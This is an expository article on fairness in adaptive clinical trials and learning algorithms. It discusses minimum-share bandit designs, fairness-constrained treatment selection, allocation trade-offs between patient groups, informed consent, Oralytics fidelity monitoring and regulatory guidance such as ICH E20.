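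*Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* proposes F-CTSD, a design that aims to find the best treatment for each group with as few patients as possible, while guaranteeing every treatment a minimum share of the patients in every group. After each outcome, F-CTSD calculates which division of patients would best distinguish each group's leading treatment from the others, subject to the minimum shares. It then assigns the next patient at random, using those proportions as probabilities. It stops when the estimated risk of error, summed across the groups, is low enough, and recommends the treatment with the highest average outcome in each group.

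In the long run, the minimum shares can multiply the number of patients needed by at most one divided by the smallest share, or ten if that share is 10%. The actual increase may be much smaller. If a trial compares two treatments with equally variable outcomes, an even split is already the quickest way to tell them apart, so a minimum share adds no patients. The increase comes from having to keep trying treatments that are clearly worse than the rest.

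The error limit protects small groups much less than the minimum shares do. Because it weights errors by group size, a 5% limit allows a group that makes up 5% of patients to get the wrong recommendation every time, as long as every other group always gets the right one. A separate 5% limit for each group would prevent this but would make the trial longer.

In simulations with ten groups, ten treatments and a minimum share of 1%, F-CTSD needed about 170 patients on average, compared with 115 for a similar design without minimum shares. With 170 patients, the groups average 17 each, and 1% of 17 is about a sixth of a patient. The minimum therefore guarantees almost nothing in practice for a small group, which may finish the trial without any of its patients having received a particular treatment.

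The researchers also tested the design on a registry of COVID-19 trials, with 29 groups and 11 types of treatment. The reward was whether a study had posted its results, so the test did not measure patients' health. Some of the reported figures are impossible as defined. With a minimum share of 1%, no treatment can fall short by more than one percentage point, but the article reports average shortfalls of 1.24 and 1.18 points for two of the rival methods.

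### Protecting the group that does worst

Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026), in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, apply fairness to the treatment recommended at the end of a trial. They consider cases in which everyone has to get the same treatment, perhaps because doctors can't tell who belongs to which group. They exclude any treatment that falls below a minimum standard in at least one group, then pick the remaining treatment with the best average effect. Suppose treatment A has an effect of 1 in each of two equally sized groups, while treatment C has an effect of 4 in one and −1 in the other. C has the higher average effect, 1.5 against 1, but if the minimum standard is that no group is harmed, C is excluded and A is recommended.

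They illustrate the rule with data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. Success meant being alive after 14 days without another stroke or major bleeding, and the minimum standard was a success rate of 83.3% in each age group.

| Treatment | Under 80 | 80 or over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 89.3% | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Heparin | 87.5% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
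| Both | 87.1% | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| Neither | 90.1% | 82.5% | 88.0% |

Giving neither drug has the highest average but fails the standard in older patients, so the rule selects aspirin. This results in about one fewer success per 1,000 patients overall. The choice depends heavily on the standard. At 82%, the rule would select giving neither drug, and at 85%, no treatment would qualify. Assuming the four treatments had equal numbers of older patients, the 1.8-point difference between aspirin and neither drug in that group has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so even this very large trial doesn't clearly show which is better for older patients.

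A hospital also knows its patients' ages, so it could give aspirin only to those aged 80 or over. On these figures, that would raise the overall rate to 88.5%, with no conflict between the groups. When doctors can see the relevant difference between patients, separate recommendations may be better than a compromise.

Protecting a group in the final recommendation can mean experimenting on it more. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm chooses which group to recruit from next, and in one of their simulations it sampled most heavily where a treatment was close to failing the standard. In their simulation of the stroke trial, with 6,000 patients drawn from the real records, the algorithm chose aspirin 74% of the time, compared with 63% for equal sampling. The rule does not account for who bears the burden of producing that evidence.

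### One drug, two groups and five ways to test it

An example shows how much these ideas of fairness can differ. A programme has 800 patients in group A, 200 in group B, and enough of a new drug to test it on 100 patients. The rest get the standard drug. Because the new drug may work differently in the two groups, the programme analyzes each group separately.

Suppose the new drug is worse in both groups. In group A, the new drug succeeds in 60% of patients and the standard drug in 70%. In group B, the rates are 30% and 50%. The last two columns show the margin of error on the difference between the drugs' success rates.

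| Rule | Patients on the new drug, A and B | Successes lost per 100 patients, A | Successes lost per 100 patients, B | Total lost | Margin, A | Margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 80 and 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | ±11 | ±21 |
| Equal regret per patient | 89 and 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.1 | ±11 | ±28 |
| Equal regret per group | 67 and 33 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 13.3 | ±12 | ±17 |
| Equal accuracy | 45 and 55 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 15.5 | ±15 | ±15 |
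| Priority to worst-off patients | 100 and 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 10.0 | ±10 | No comparison |

Equal exposure gives both groups the same chance of receiving the new drug, but patients in group B lose twice as much on average as those in group A, because the drug is worse for them. Equalizing regret per patient corrects this by testing the drug on fewer group B patients, which makes the evidence about that group less precise. Equalizing regret per group increases the average loss in group B to four times that in group A, because group B has only a quarter as many patients.

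Equal accuracy conflicts most sharply with equal regret. To estimate the drug's effect as precisely in the small group as in the large one, the programme has to test it on more than a quarter of group B, whose members then lose almost ten times as much per person as group A's. This raises the chance of a statistically significant result in group B to about three in four, from less than one in two under equal exposure. Accuracy could also mean an equal chance of recommending the right drug. About 18 tests in group B would then be enough, because the difference between the drugs is twice as large there, but no one would know the size of that difference before the trial.

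Priority to the worst-off leaves the programme with no evidence about the new drug in group B, whose results on the standard drug are already poor, although it appears to spare the group from exploration with the smallest total loss. If the next drug might help group B, this rule protects the group's current patients but could leave future ones worse off.

Priority to the worst-off also requires the opposite allocation if the drug works. If it succeeded in 80% of group A and 70% of group B, receiving it would be an advantage, and the rule would give all 100 courses to group B. The programme has to choose before it knows whether the test is a burden or a benefit. Equal exposure avoids this problem because it allocates 80 and 20 courses in either case, and this is probably the strongest practical argument for it.

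The Nash rule has no shared benefit to divide here, because neither group's data help the other. If the drug were known to work equally well in both groups, group B could be spared from testing and its doctors could still use the evidence from group A. The severity of the conflict therefore depends on whether results from one group apply to the other, which is a medical question that can't be settled by choosing a fairness rule.

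### Asking people which trade-off they prefer

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) argues that designers should ask the people concerned how they would balance the consequences, instead of adopting a general rule. In its non-medical example, a public defender's office in California can pay for some clients' rides to court, and a client who misses a court date may be jailed. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the court than white clients, so their rides cost more. In a calculation with a budget of about $80,000, a policy that bought the most court appearances per dollar would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

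In a survey about a similar case with Black and white residents, the vast majority of 136 people, chosen to be representative of Americans, would accept somewhat fewer appearances overall so that more rides went to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both preferred, on average, to give about half of the rides to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party.

The next step is to turn such preferences into a formula:

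value of a policy = average benefit − the sum over groups of λ × |spending per person in the group − average spending per person|

The parameter λ sets how much a difference in spending matters. In the main simulation it was 0.004, so a one-dollar gap between a group's average spending and the overall average counted as much as four missed court dates per 1,000 clients. The program chooses help for the first clients at random and estimates how much each kind improves attendance. It then repeatedly calculates the highest-value policy the budget allows, using Thompson sampling or another bandit rule to decide how much to explore.

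The table shows how much less than the $5 average the program spent on each Vietnamese client, over 2,000 simulations of 1,000 people.

| Learning rule | Shortfall without the penalty | Shortfall with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds | $3.36 | $2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | $2.19 | $1.21 |
| Epsilon-greedy | $2.38 | $1.29 |

The penalty reduced the gap by about a dollar but didn't close it, as expected from a mild preference. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also found that the penalty didn't change their upper limits on the number of people needed for a trial. A program can calculate a policy's spending on each group without learning about outcomes. A preference for equal benefits would be harder to satisfy, because the program would first have to learn how well the help works in each group.

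A health programme could ask its patients about their preferences in the same way, perhaps with a table like the one for the new drug. But the survey asked how to share out rides that were assumed to help, not who should test a treatment that might be worse than the usual one. People who want a disadvantaged group to get more of a benefit might also want it to bear less of a risk. Averaging very different opinions also produces a trade-off that many people would reject. The law may not allow a programme to act on every preference either. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that agencies are often not allowed to use race to allocate resources, and might have to use location or income instead.

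## Consent, monitoring and approval of systems that keep learning

Before a trial begins, designers can ask people how exploration should be shared, but they can rarely act on the answer once the trial is under way. In their 2022 guidelines, Trella and colleagues call the design decisions a "one-way door" because altering the algorithm during a registered trial would jeopardize the trial's validity.

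### What designers fix before the first patient

A learning program's estimates change throughout a trial, but the rule for changing them normally stays the same. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, explain that the algorithm is part of the treatment being tested, so the trial's protocol (its written plan) has to specify how the algorithm learns. For an app such as Oralytics, this includes the reward, the facts the program uses about each person, whether it pools data, how often it updates and the minimum assignment probability. A drug trial's protocol also needs rules for stopping early.

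Suppose a team notices after three months that messages seem to help men more than women, and reduces exploration for women. The team might have decided differently if the early results had differed by chance. Since no formula describes that decision, later analysts cannot properly correct for it.

During the MiWaves pilot study, the developers found a bug that made the program misjudge the time of day. They fixed it while the study was running and gave the corrected program a new version number, so analysts can tell which version made each decision.

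A fixed plan can harm small groups if recruitment falls short. In the earlier example of an app that makes 90 decisions about each person, a group of 50 needs a floor of about 22% for 80% power. If only 40 people from that group join, power falls to about 71%, and restoring it would take a floor of about 32%. The protocol could state from the start how the floor will rise if fewer members of the group enrol. Early outcomes would then not directly influence the floor.

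Before a trial can begin, regulators and ethics committees review the protocol. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles regulatory approval and independent institutional review boards judge the ethics, according to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*. A widely cited list of seven ethical requirements includes fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, and informed consent. But in 2022, neither the United States nor the European Union had guidance specific to machine learning in clinical research. SPIRIT-AI, the international standard for AI trial protocols, mentioned fairness only briefly.

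A committee could approve a pooled model without seeing what it might do to a small group. Designers could often show this, because they compare candidate algorithms in simulated trials before choosing one. The 2022 guidelines recommend checking results for the worst-off quarter of simulated users as well as the average. A committee could also ask for results by age or language, and for simulations in which a small group needs the opposite treatment from the majority.

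### What participants would need to know

The consent form for an ordinary trial can explain that each person has a 50% chance of getting either treatment. In an adaptive trial, participants need to know that these odds change in response to other people's outcomes, and by how much they can change. If the chance of getting either treatment can't fall below 20%, the form could explain that about one person in five will get the treatment that looks worse at the time, even when the evidence strongly favours the other. It should also disclose whether personal characteristics such as age affect the odds, and whether enrolling later tends to improve a person's chance of getting the better treatment.

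Promising participants a better chance of getting the better treatment would be misleading. The first patients usually have equal odds, and if early results favor the worse treatment by chance, later patients can have worse than equal odds, as happened in some of the simulated trials described earlier.

Patients might also want to know the current odds, but disclosing them can reveal the trial's results. Suppose a trial uses Thall and Wathen's damped rule with c = 1/2, and a patient learns that the chance of getting treatment B is now 77%. Anyone who knows the rule can work backwards:

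P / (1 − P) = (0.77 / 0.23)² = 11.2, so P = 92%

The patient now knows that B is probably better and may refuse to risk getting A. Doctors who know this may change whom they enrol. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, therefore advises trial sponsors to limit what people can infer from the odds. Its draft guideline, published by the FDA as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), suggests that sponsors could put details of the adaptation rule in a confidential document, while keeping consent forms adequate. A reasonable compromise would be to tell participants the lowest and highest possible odds and, in general terms, how the program changes them, but not the current odds. The drawback is that someone who joins when the odds are 77 to 23 signs the same form as someone who joined when they were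 even.

In the Boston ECMO trial, doctors asked for consent only after infants had been assigned to a treatment, and only from the parents of those assigned to ECMO. The other parents didn't have to hear about a treatment their child would not get, but they also had no chance to object.

Even in ordinary trials, many participants do not understand that chance decides their treatment, and some believe that a doctor chose it for them. Adaptive odds could reinforce this belief, because a program that favours the more successful treatment sounds like a doctor choosing the best one. In PEARL's exit survey, nearly half of the control participants who responded recommended messages they had never received, which suggests that people can also be confused about what a study gave them.

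Researchers can test comprehension by asking participants whether they could still get the treatment that is doing worse, and whose results affect their chances of getting each treatment. They should compare the answers between language and education groups. If one group understands much less than the others, its members may be taking part in exploration that they haven't meaningfully agreed to.

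### When improving a product becomes research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". They apply to studies the government conducts or funds, and the FDA has its own rules for trials of the products it regulates. A company that tests two reminders only to improve its own app may fall outside both sets of rules. The same test would probably count as research if a federally funded university ran it to find out what motivates people with diabetes, even though the users' experience would be identical.

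What users should be told about a test depends less on its purpose than on whether the program gives people an option predicted to be worse for them, how much they could lose, and whether they can refuse and still use the service. Most people would expect to be asked before a program experimented with their warfarin dose, but few would expect to sign a form before an app tried a new greeting.

The purpose of a minimum assignment probability can help identify the cases in between. A program may keep trying an option that looks worse because it could still turn out to suit the same user. But if the minimum exists mainly so that researchers can compare the options later, the user gives up some benefit to produce knowledge for others. That is a strong reason to ask for consent, whatever the company calls it.

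Consent is harder to obtain in outreach programmes. If SAHELI started making some of its calls at random to explore, neither the women who got these calls nor those who missed out would know. Asking them all for permission would require contacting them, which is the service in short supply. US rules allow an ethics board to waive consent for research that poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Even with a waiver, ARMMAN could tell women at registration that it sometimes chooses at random whom to call.

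If members of one group decline exploration more often than others, the system learns less about that group, as it does when outcomes are missing. The people running the programme should still respect these refusals, but they could find out whether patients object to the experiment itself or to how it was explained.

### What the Oralytics team monitored

Once people have agreed to take part, someone has to make sure the program does what they agreed to. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe how they did this in Oralytics. Every day, staff checked a dashboard that showed how many prompts each participant had received. If the number was outside preset limits, they contacted the engineers. The software also ran its own checks and emailed the engineers about serious problems.

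The team sorted problems into three levels.

| Level | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The program selects far too many or too few prompts for someone, or the database fails to save data | Automatic email and immediate attention |
| Yellow | The program can't obtain or read data from the toothbrush or app | Automatic email, but a less urgent repair because a fallback keeps the prompts going |
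| Green | A problem that analysts will need to account for after the trial | A record of what happened, when and to whom |

Oralytics had a *fallback*, a simple procedure that takes over when the normal one fails. If any step in choosing prompts failed, the program used a schedule that sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. If data arrived late or damaged, it stored them but did not learn from them.

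A second fallback protected people whose phones stopped receiving new schedules. Each schedule covered the full 70 days. For the first day, the program used current information about the participant. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used the latest available brushing average and assumed that the person had not opened the app. After that, it gave every prompt a probability of 50%.

By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red problems. In one yellow incident, the program's requests exceeded a per-minute limit as more people joined the trial, so it couldn't obtain a participant's app data. The engineers solved this by making the requests more efficient. In a green incident, staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the system had not waited long enough for the program's reply and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers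 fixed the problem on the next business day and recorded which people and decisions it had affected.

The green incident was probably worse than the yellow one for the people who got no prompts. The levels partly reflect which component was at fault, because Trella and colleagues designed them around the tasks the learning algorithm performs. A monitoring system designed around patients would rank failures by how much treatment patients lost.

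Fallbacks can also affect some groups more than others. A participant who didn't open the app for several weeks could end up on the 50% schedule, whatever the program had learned in the meantime. Evening prompts seemed to help some of the people who hadn't opened the app. If the program would otherwise have sent one of them a prompt 80% of the time, the fallback would send them 30 fewer prompts per 100 decisions. Older people or people with unreliable internet access might end up on the fallback schedule more often.

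Other failures mainly damage the evidence. The Oralytics toothbrush had no memory, so a poor Bluetooth or Wi-Fi connection could permanently erase the data from a brushing session. In one HeartSteps deployment, the program replaced late step counts with estimates, but the real counts later overwrote them. Ghosh and colleagues report that analysts could then no longer reconstruct some of the program's decisions. If late data are more common in one group, checking how the program treated that group also becomes harder.

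### Checks that could be made for each group

None of the Oralytics checks that Trella and colleagues describe compares patient groups. A team could add four measures using data that many programs already store.

| Measure | What to calculate for each group | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of decisions that went to each arm, compared with the recorded probabilities | Undelivered treatment or an unequal share of exploration |
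| Missing data | Share of decisions made with old data or a fallback, and share of outcomes missing | A group that gets less personal treatment or has less influence on learning |
| Outcomes | Average outcome on each arm, with a margin of error | Serious harm or a large difference in benefit |
| Error | Difference between predicted and actual outcomes on each arm | A pooled model that doesn't fit the group |

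Checks on individual users and on the trial as a whole can both miss a problem that a check on each patient group would find. Suppose an app has 70 users, seven of whom use it in Spanish. It makes 14 decisions a week about each user and is meant to send a message with 50% probability each time, but a translation fault lowers this to 30% for the Spanish speakers. Each of them gets about four messages a week instead of seven, and chance alone would produce a count that low in about one week out of 11. The total for all users falls from 490 to about 470, which is low enough to occur by chance in about one week out of ten. But the Spanish speakers together get about 29 messages instead of 49, and a total that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks.

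The recorded probabilities help explain such a gap. If the program recorded a probability of 50% for these decisions, the messages are probably getting lost in delivery. If it recorded 30%, it has learned to send fewer, and the team can check whether it learned this from the Spanish speakers' own outcomes or from other patients' outcomes.

Averages can also hide differences between groups in how much data is missing. A programme that uses a fallback for 10% of its decisions might use it for 5% of decisions about the majority and 55% of decisions about a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

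Prediction errors can give an early warning that a pooled model doesn't fit one group. In the earlier 90/10 example, the model predicts that treatment 1 will succeed in 58.5% of patients, but it succeeds in only 45% of group B. An 80% chance of detecting that error would require about 105 group B patients on treatment 1, while the same chance of detecting a difference between the two treatments within the group would require 770. The error wouldn't show that treatment 2 is better, since group B might do worse on both. The team therefore has to check both arms, which is possible only if some patients in group B still get treatment 2.

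More checks also bring more false alarms. Four measures in ten groups, checked daily for 70 days, add up to 2,800 checks. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would get about 140. A threshold of one in 1,000 would reduce this to about three, but the team would also miss more real problems in small groups. It would be sensible to check deliveries and missing data daily, and outcomes much less often.

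E20 recommends that only an independent monitoring committee and its statisticians, not the team running the study, see the results for each arm of a drug trial. If the assignment odds depend on outcomes, exposure figures should also go only to the committee, because they can reveal which treatment is doing better. The committee would need instructions on what to do if one patient group appeared to be doing badly, such as pausing enrolment from that group or returning its members to equal odds.

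Published figures from some deployed systems could be part of such a report, including SAHELI's on who received calls and DIAMANTE's on clinic patients and online recruits. But neither set covers all four measures by group.

### What regulators ask for

The ICH's members endorsed the draft of E20 for public comment on 25 June 2025. The FDA published it as draft guidance. Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding, so a sponsor can use another approach that satisfies the law. The European Union accepted comments until 30 November 2025, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* (2025). E20 was still not final after the ICH's meeting in June 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists only an annex on good clinical practice as newly adopted at that meeting. The ICH scheduled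 its next meeting for November.

Until E20 is final, existing regional guidance remains valid. In the United States, that guidance is FDA's November 2019 document on adaptive trials of drugs and biologics. According to MedPath's *ICH releases draft E20 guideline on adaptive clinical trial designs*, the two documents have the same core principles.

The ICH E20 guideline mainly covers confirmatory trials, the late-stage studies that support a drug's approval, so it would not govern an app that reminds people to brush their teeth. Sponsors following it should specify possible changes in advance, justify them, limit their number and complexity, and compare the design with simpler ones. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies and European industry groups objected that E20 seems to require more justification for adaptive designs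 than for fixed ones. The objection has some force, because a fixed design can also expose patients to an inferior treatment longer than necessary. But a fixed design is less likely to leave one treatment with almost no patients from a small group.

E20 deals with subgroups most directly in its guidance on trials that might end early, where it advises sponsors to schedule interim analyses late enough to provide sufficient information about safety and relevant subgroups. If a trial planned to enrol 400 patients, including 40 from a small group, stopping after 200 would leave about 20 from that group. The margin of error for the difference between treatments in that group would rise from about 31 percentage points to 44. E20 sets no minimum number of patients per subgroup, so sponsors and regulators have to decide what is sufficient.

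The draft also covers trials that may stop enrolling part of the population after an interim analysis. Sponsors must have a scientific reason to expect that one subpopulation will benefit more, and must name the candidate populations in advance. If the trial continues with everyone, it should provide adequate information about patients outside that subpopulation, and the protocol should state what effect in those patients would justify approving the drug for all. These safeguards are valuable because early results can mislead. In a group with 100 patients at the interim analysis, a drug with a true benefit of ten points would look useless or harmful about one time in six.

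The main problem E20 identifies with response-adaptive randomization is that patients or their care may change over time. It suggests, as one solution, changing the assignment probabilities at only one or a few interim analyses, far fewer than the weekly updates in Oralytics. It also warns that shifting patients towards the most effective treatment could leave too little evidence about one that is slightly less effective but safer. This could matter particularly to older patients, who may tolerate side effects less well. However, the section on response-adaptive randomization contains no recommendation that sponsors report assignments by patient group.

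The same principles apply to trials that use Bayesian methods. On its page about the draft, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the European Medicines Agency invites further examples of where such methods could be useful. FDA issued separate draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026. For small groups, it is important how much a trial may borrow from other patients' results, because this determines whether an apparent benefit in the group comes mostly from the group's own data.

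A US law of December 2022 lets the maker of a medical device get planned changes to an approved product authorized in advance, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them and what effects they could have, and can then make them without a new application each time. If the plan tests only average performance, an update could pass even if it improved results by two points for 90% of patients and worsened them by ten points for the rest, because the average would still rise by 0.8 points. A limit on how far any group's results may fall would prevent this, if there were enough data on each group. Many apps that only encourage healthy habits are not regulated as medical devices, so these rules would not protect their users.

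The 2022 law also requires the sponsors of most late-stage drug trials to submit a diversity action plan with enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in June 2024, but the requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the guidance becomes final. Enrolment goals do not control which treatments patients receive after they join. A trial could meet its goal by enrolling 100 patients from a group but assign 90 of them to the same treatment. The comparison between treatments for that group would then have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points.
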